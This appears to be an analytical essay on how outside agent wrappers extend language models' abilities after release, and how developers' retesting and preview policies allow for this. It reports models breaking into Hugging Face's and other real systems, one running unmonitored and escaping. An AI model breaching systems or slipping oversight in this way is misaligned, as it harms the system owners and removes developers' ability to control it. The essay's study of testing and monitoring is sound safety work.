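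Starace's results with Anthropic's models are evidence that the wrapper still matters, despite the doubts about tools and failed runs. A study of data curation, the job of choosing which examples to train a model on, is further evidence. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached an average score of 33.7 after ten rounds of trial and error, compared with 31.9 for random choice and 33.3 for the best published method in the comparison.

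The agents ran the process reliably but explored little. In one session, only two of Claude Code's ten rounds tried a new kind of selection, and most of the others adjusted the proportions of different sources. Giving agents a list of strategies or access to research papers made little difference. Kang and colleagues then required the agent to cite, carry out and adapt a published method in every round. The resulting policy beat strong published methods that used ten times as much data. The requirement was a set of rules in the prompt, which an outsider would need little time to write once somebody had found that it worked.

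Developers' training may also improve models more narrowly than benchmark scores suggest. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested open models that other researchers had trained on records of agents solving SWE-bench-style tasks. The models showed limited gains or none on different programming tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. They ran without an agent wrapper, so the tests may have missed skills that only appear inside one.

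How much a wrapper adds to a closed model therefore seems to depend on the task. For programming with a shell, a basic wrapper may perform nearly as well as the best one from the day of release. For web research, long games and open-ended experiments, outsiders can find large improvements after release, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

### Why the nine-month gap in published research is a different measure

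A much larger study seems to provide a number for the delay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited research papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. They searched 112,303 records, kept 18,574 papers, and could read the full text of 4,766. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model available at the time of the test. They measured strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index.

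The median paper tested a model 10.85 points behind the frontier. A September 2026 revision of the audit gives 10.45 points, based on the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. Starace and others quote the first figure as a result for 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is the number of full texts. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, 10.85 points equals roughly nine months of progress.

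Gringras and Salahshoor call the difference the "publication elicitation gap", but it doesn't measure an elicitation lag, because a model has the same index score whatever wrapper a researcher used. A paper that tests last year's model in an excellent wrapper has a large gap, while one that tests the newest model in a chat window with no tools has none, even though the second paper may underestimate what AI can do by more than the first.

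Much of the gap comes from which models academics choose to test and how long their papers take to publish. A frontier model that reasons at length can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper model from the same company, so researchers often pick the cheaper one. Among 4,014 papers that passed over a stronger model from the same family, the typical difference was more than 12 points. Papers also take months to publish. When a paper didn't give its test date, the auditors generally assumed it was 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers in the revised analysis that stated the date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Those papers may be more careful than average, so their smaller gap doesn't prove that the assumption is wrong.

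In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or earlier. Most of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which the auditors treated as GPT-3.5. When the auditors instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to about 9 points.

The elicitation lag is hard to reconstruct from published work. Plotting the best score by date requires the date of each test and a description of the wrapper, but only 18.4% of the full texts in the audit gave a test date. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on.

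## Using the lag in release and retesting decisions

A developer has to decide how widely to release a new model at first and when to test it again. The time outsiders need to build agents on the model bears on both decisions. The argument for taking it into account starts from iterative deployment and has four steps:

1. A developer learns about a model's risks by watching people use it, and can fix problems before they grow.
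2. This works only if a new power first appears in a weak form, so that early failures do little damage.
3. Wrappers give a model new powers without a new model release.
4. The time outsiders take to build wrappers therefore helps determine how gradual the change is, and the developer should plan its releases and tests around that time.

### How well the steps hold up

OpenAI could widen access to ChatGPT plugins in steps because the plugins were part of its own product. With an outside wrapper, the developer receives the text that passes through its API and has to infer what happened on the user's computer. If outsiders run an open model on their own machines, the developer receives nothing. Time to observe therefore helps only a developer that can collect evidence of use and does so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, includes monitoring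 models after release for this purpose.

Early agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI were weak and rarely finished a job. But an agent can also look weak because of its wrapper. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so anyone who had watched the model fail in the original wrapper would have underestimated it.

Some capabilities now appear in a strong form before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that the leading companies' models can plan and carry out attacks, especially with their safeguards lowered. In these cases, nobody outside the companies had seen a weaker version of the capability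 first.

The third step is less reliable for programming with a shell than for web research or long games, because a basic wrapper may already be close to the best for shell programming.

The last step needs a correction, because the publication lag only gives the day a power arrives. How gradually the power grows depends on the time between the first crude wrapper and one that works well:

```
time to observe = elicitation lag − publication lag
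```

AutoGPT came out 16 days after GPT-4's announcement, but reliable autonomy took far longer, so people had a long time to see what such agents did. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, both lags were zero, which left no time to observe. A developer that knew only the publication lag would see a 16-day difference between the two cases and miss the much larger difference in how long reliable autonomy took.

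### Is a short lag safer?

Some AI safety researchers think a short lag makes AI safer because it reduces overhang, which is ability that a model has but nobody uses. Suppose a model could do 60% of some dangerous job in the best possible wrapper but only 10% as a chatbot. If hobbyists start building agents immediately, the public may see the figure rise to 20%, then 30%, with many embarrassing failures along the way. If nobody tries for two years and a well-funded company then does the work in a month, the figure jumps from 10% to 60% before anyone has prepared. The jump would probably be even larger, because the company would likely have a better model by then.

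On this view, early wrappers use up the easy improvements while models are still too weak to do much harm. Governments and companies also learn what to expect from visible failures. Mowshowitz made a similar point in April 2023 when he welcomed AutoGPT.

Critics reply that early agents also attract money and attention, which speeds up AI development as a whole. The defenders accept part of this but value later time more highly. Suppose early work on wrappers brings dangerous AI ten days sooner, and the shortage of easy improvements then slows progress by five days. The result is a net benefit only if a later day is worth more than two early ones. The defenders think it could be, since many more people would be working on safety by then and would have more realistic systems to study.

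The overhang argument also assumes that a sudden jump in ability leads to a bad outcome. This requires that the ability be dangerous and that the people who would defend against it need warning. A jump in the ability to fill in spreadsheets, for example, would surprise people without endangering them.

Some people also welcomed the early agents because their plans were in plain English, but critics doubt that agents' plans will stay readable. Developers increasingly train models to carry out long tasks, so more of an agent's skill is in the model and less is in steps a person can read. People may therefore learn little from AutoGPT about how such agents fail.

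Others consider a short lag dangerous because it leaves the developer no time to study the model before outsiders' agents change what it can do. In two weeks, a company can barely collect reports of how people use a chatbot, let alone fix the problems it finds.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the strength of each depends on how good the first agents are. In 2023 the first agents were poor, so a short lag meant a long period of visible failure, as the defenders hoped. By 2026 good wrappers often existed before the model was released. Outsiders' wrappers no longer leave much ability unused between releases, but the whole improvement from a new model can reach users on its first day. When that happens, the developer has to make its observations before the release.

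Both sides can accept testing a model in wrappers before release, at least for agents that outsiders would build within weeks anyway. Testing these agents in a closed environment first gives the developer information at little extra risk. But if the developer designs a much better agent than outsiders would have built and then publishes the design, it gives outsiders the kind of agent the testing was meant to warn about.

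### A 180-day retest

Suppose a developer tests a model as a chatbot, releases it, and plans to retest it after 180 days. If outsiders publish an agent built on it between day 2 and day 16, the range of dates for AutoGPT's first public version, the developer's results are out of date for the 164 to 178 days before the retest.

| Days until retest | Out of date if the wrapper appears on day 2 | Out of date if it appears on day 16 |
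|---|---|---|
| 180 | 178 days (99% of the interval) | 164 days (91%) |
| 90 | 88 days (98%) | 74 days (82%) |
| 30 | 28 days (93%) | 14 days (47%) |

Retesting twice as often shortens the interval between tests by 90 days, but the results are still out of date for at least 82% of the shorter interval. If a wrapper appeared on day 2, even monthly test results would be out of date for most of the first month. A developer can't solve the problem by testing more often, because a wrapper can be ready before a careful test is finished.

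If a developer tests a model in the best public wrappers before release, the results stay current until somebody finds a wrapper that works substantially better. An ordinary wrapper that appears on day 2 doesn't make them out of date, because the developer has already tested one like it.

In the hypothetical example used to illustrate the elicitation lag, the model's best score rose from 40% at release to 48% on day 20 and 58% on day 75. Suppose the task is dangerous and the developer has decided that a score above 55% requires stronger safeguards. Before release, the developer tests the model in a simple wrapper and gets 40%, which is 15 points below the threshold. Outsiders exceed the threshold on day 75. If the developer waits until day 180 to test again, it learns this 105 days late.

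The developer could instead retest whenever a public wrapper beats the developer's last result by five points. Under that rule, it would start one test on day 20, which would show that only seven points of the margin remain, and another on day 75. If each test takes ten days, the developer would learn on day 85 that the model has passed the limit, 10 days late rather than 105. It could also have strengthened the safeguards after the first result on day 30, without waiting for the model to reach the limit. The rule depends on someone publishing scores for a comparable task. For dangerous tasks, often no one does, so the developer would have to run new wrappers through its own tests.

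It is also better to test a model with several wrappers than with one. In Starace's experiment on GAIA, the best wrapper for one model was among the worst for another, so a developer that tried only last year's favourite could underestimate its new model. The testing program Inspect makes it easier to use several, since it can run Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as the agents in a test. Any selection will still miss the wrappers that people keep private or have yet to invent.

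The Hugging Face incident showed that running the strongest available agent in the laboratory carries its own risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, and early signs that Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and, as of 18 August, was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation and is mandatory for the most capable training runs. A model can therefore need an agent's safeguards before its public release.

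### How long a preview should last

The lag can also help a developer decide how long to limit access. A preview shows how people use agents only if it outlasts the time they need to build one:

```
length of preview ≥ publication lag + time wanted for observation
```

If outsiders take 16 days to build an agent on a new model and the developer wants 60 days of observation, the preview has to last at least 76 days. If the wrappers already support the model, 60 days are enough. GPT-4's API waiting list gave OpenAI 98 days in which only a limited group could run AutoGPT on the model.

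The formula works only if the preview includes people who build wrappers. A preview for a few companies with finished products, such as Stripe and Duolingo for GPT-4, would probably have shown OpenAI little about autonomous agents. The formula also doesn't account for the elicitation lag. The best wrapper may appear well after the preview ends, so the developer still needs a rule for retesting.

### What the companies' policies require

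Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a published policy for severe risks. All three policies cover the timing of assessments, but none lists a new outside wrapper as a reason for an immediate retest.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closest. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the policy's first major revision. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and tooling would include many wrappers, so the three-month tests covered changes around the model as well as in it.

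In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its retesting interval from three months to six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements". According to Anthropic (2026), a review of the policy's history, the most recent tests before the change had finished three days late, and the extra days had improved them. Anthropic meant the longer interval to prevent rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new version only promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and would have preferred a firm commitment to test at least every six months.

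The longer interval doubles the time a new wrapper can go unexamined, but a rushed test may underestimate the model and give false reassurance. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques that outsiders use in their wrappers, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason in writing. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but without these techniques, even a test every three months could still have missed what an ordinary wrapper adds.

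The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and no longer includes the fixed retesting interval. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models, with test results for each. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat an older model's tests for each report.

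A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a new wrapper appears the day after that cutoff, and the next report comes out about 180 days after the first, the wrapper could be in use for nearly 210 days before a published report has to take it into account. Anthropic may examine the wrapper sooner, and may include more recent information in a report, but the policy doesn't require either.

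Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, the company checks for important changes after each round of further training. The check covers features such as the model's size, the kinds of input it accepts and its benchmark scores. A new wrapper doesn't trigger the check because it involves no training, and it changes neither the model's size nor the kinds of input it accepts.

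Google DeepMind tries to allow for wrappers in advance. It tests models with suitable scaffolding and extra computation to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which should warn it before a model can reach that level between assessments. If progress is faster than expected, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. A better outside wrapper could lead it to do so, but the framework leaves that decision to the company and sets no number of days. The company also acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests must be conservative.

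OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has similar provisions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) quotes the framework's commitment to test "with the best presently-available scaffolds" and its statement that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model may do in use. The framework also applies to agentic systems that substantially raise the capability frontier, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally. A new wrapper could therefore fall under the framework without any new training, but OpenAI judges what counts as substantial, and the wording seems to refer to its own systems. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

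| Policy | What leads to the next assessment | Longest wait after a new outside wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | About 90 days |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of enhancements | About 180 days, if tools count as enhancements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every three to six months, sooner for a much more capable model | About 210 days to a published report |
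| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | First external release, or a materially more capable version | No fixed limit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Includes agentic systems that substantially raise the frontier | No fixed limit stated for outsiders' agents |

The policies are thus closer to testing a model in good wrappers before release than to testing it only as a chatbot. They are weaker after release, when they rely on a margin being large enough or on the company noticing that it has become too small.

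### Can a wrapper make a tested model unsafe?

The main objection from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who work at the software company OnCorps, is that reassessment mostly follows training events, so a wrapper rewritten between two assessments goes unexamined. Their account of Anthropic is out of date because they treat the rule of fourfold compute or six months as part of the July 2026 policy, which mentions it only in the list of past changes. The objection still applies because the newer rule is tied to the calendar and to new models rather than to wrappers.

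Their theory concerns an agent that revises its own work and can change its own wrapper. Suppose each draft gets a quality score between 0 and 1. If the first draft scores 0.4, all later improvements together can add at most 0.6. Gains of 0.1 per round can therefore last no more than six rounds, and if the agent keeps improving for longer, the gains must shrink toward zero. In symbols, with *V*₀ as the first score and *η*ₜ as the gain in round *t*:

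```
η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + ... ≤ 1 − V₀
```

Beyond this arithmetic, the paper assumes that an agent can reach better drafts by rewriting its wrapper, with no change to the model, and that the model's parameters still set a ceiling no wrapper can exceed.

For example, an agent may be stuck because one of the program's tests fails at random, so it cannot tell whether a fix has worked. The agent writes a script that runs the faulty test separately and keeps it for later rounds. It can then confirm fixes it could not check before. If both assumptions hold, an unchanged model will eventually stop improving, but it can improve in sudden jumps before then. A company that checks only whether the model has changed would miss those jumps.

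The paper's experiments don't test this. In one, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 used mini-swe-agent to work on 55 software faults, with four rounds per attempt. Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, and Haiku's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. These shrinking gains fit the theory, but they could also have other causes. The program stopped working on a fault once it was solved, so solved faults added zeros to the average and the remaining ones were harder. More importantly, the agent never rewrote its wrapper.

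Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. The amount of code changed usually fell during a session, as the theory predicts. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so the decline may just reflect how people edit programs. For this reason, they call their evidence descriptive.

Starace's comparison on GAIA supports the assumption about wrappers more directly, but people wrote the wrappers in that experiment. It doesn't show whether an agent can produce similar gains by rewriting its own wrapper during a task.

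Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment to test the idea. It would keep one model fixed and give it four wrappers in turn. The first would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search the code, and the fourth could write new tools and keep them. The researchers would count the tasks that each version solved in at least one of many attempts. If the count stayed the same for all four, a company could ignore wrappers like these and check only the model without missing anything. If it rose, the company would need to track changes to the wrapper as well.

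A developer could run this experiment on its own model before release. The rise from one wrapper to the next would give a rough idea of how much margin to leave for wrappers outsiders write before the next test.
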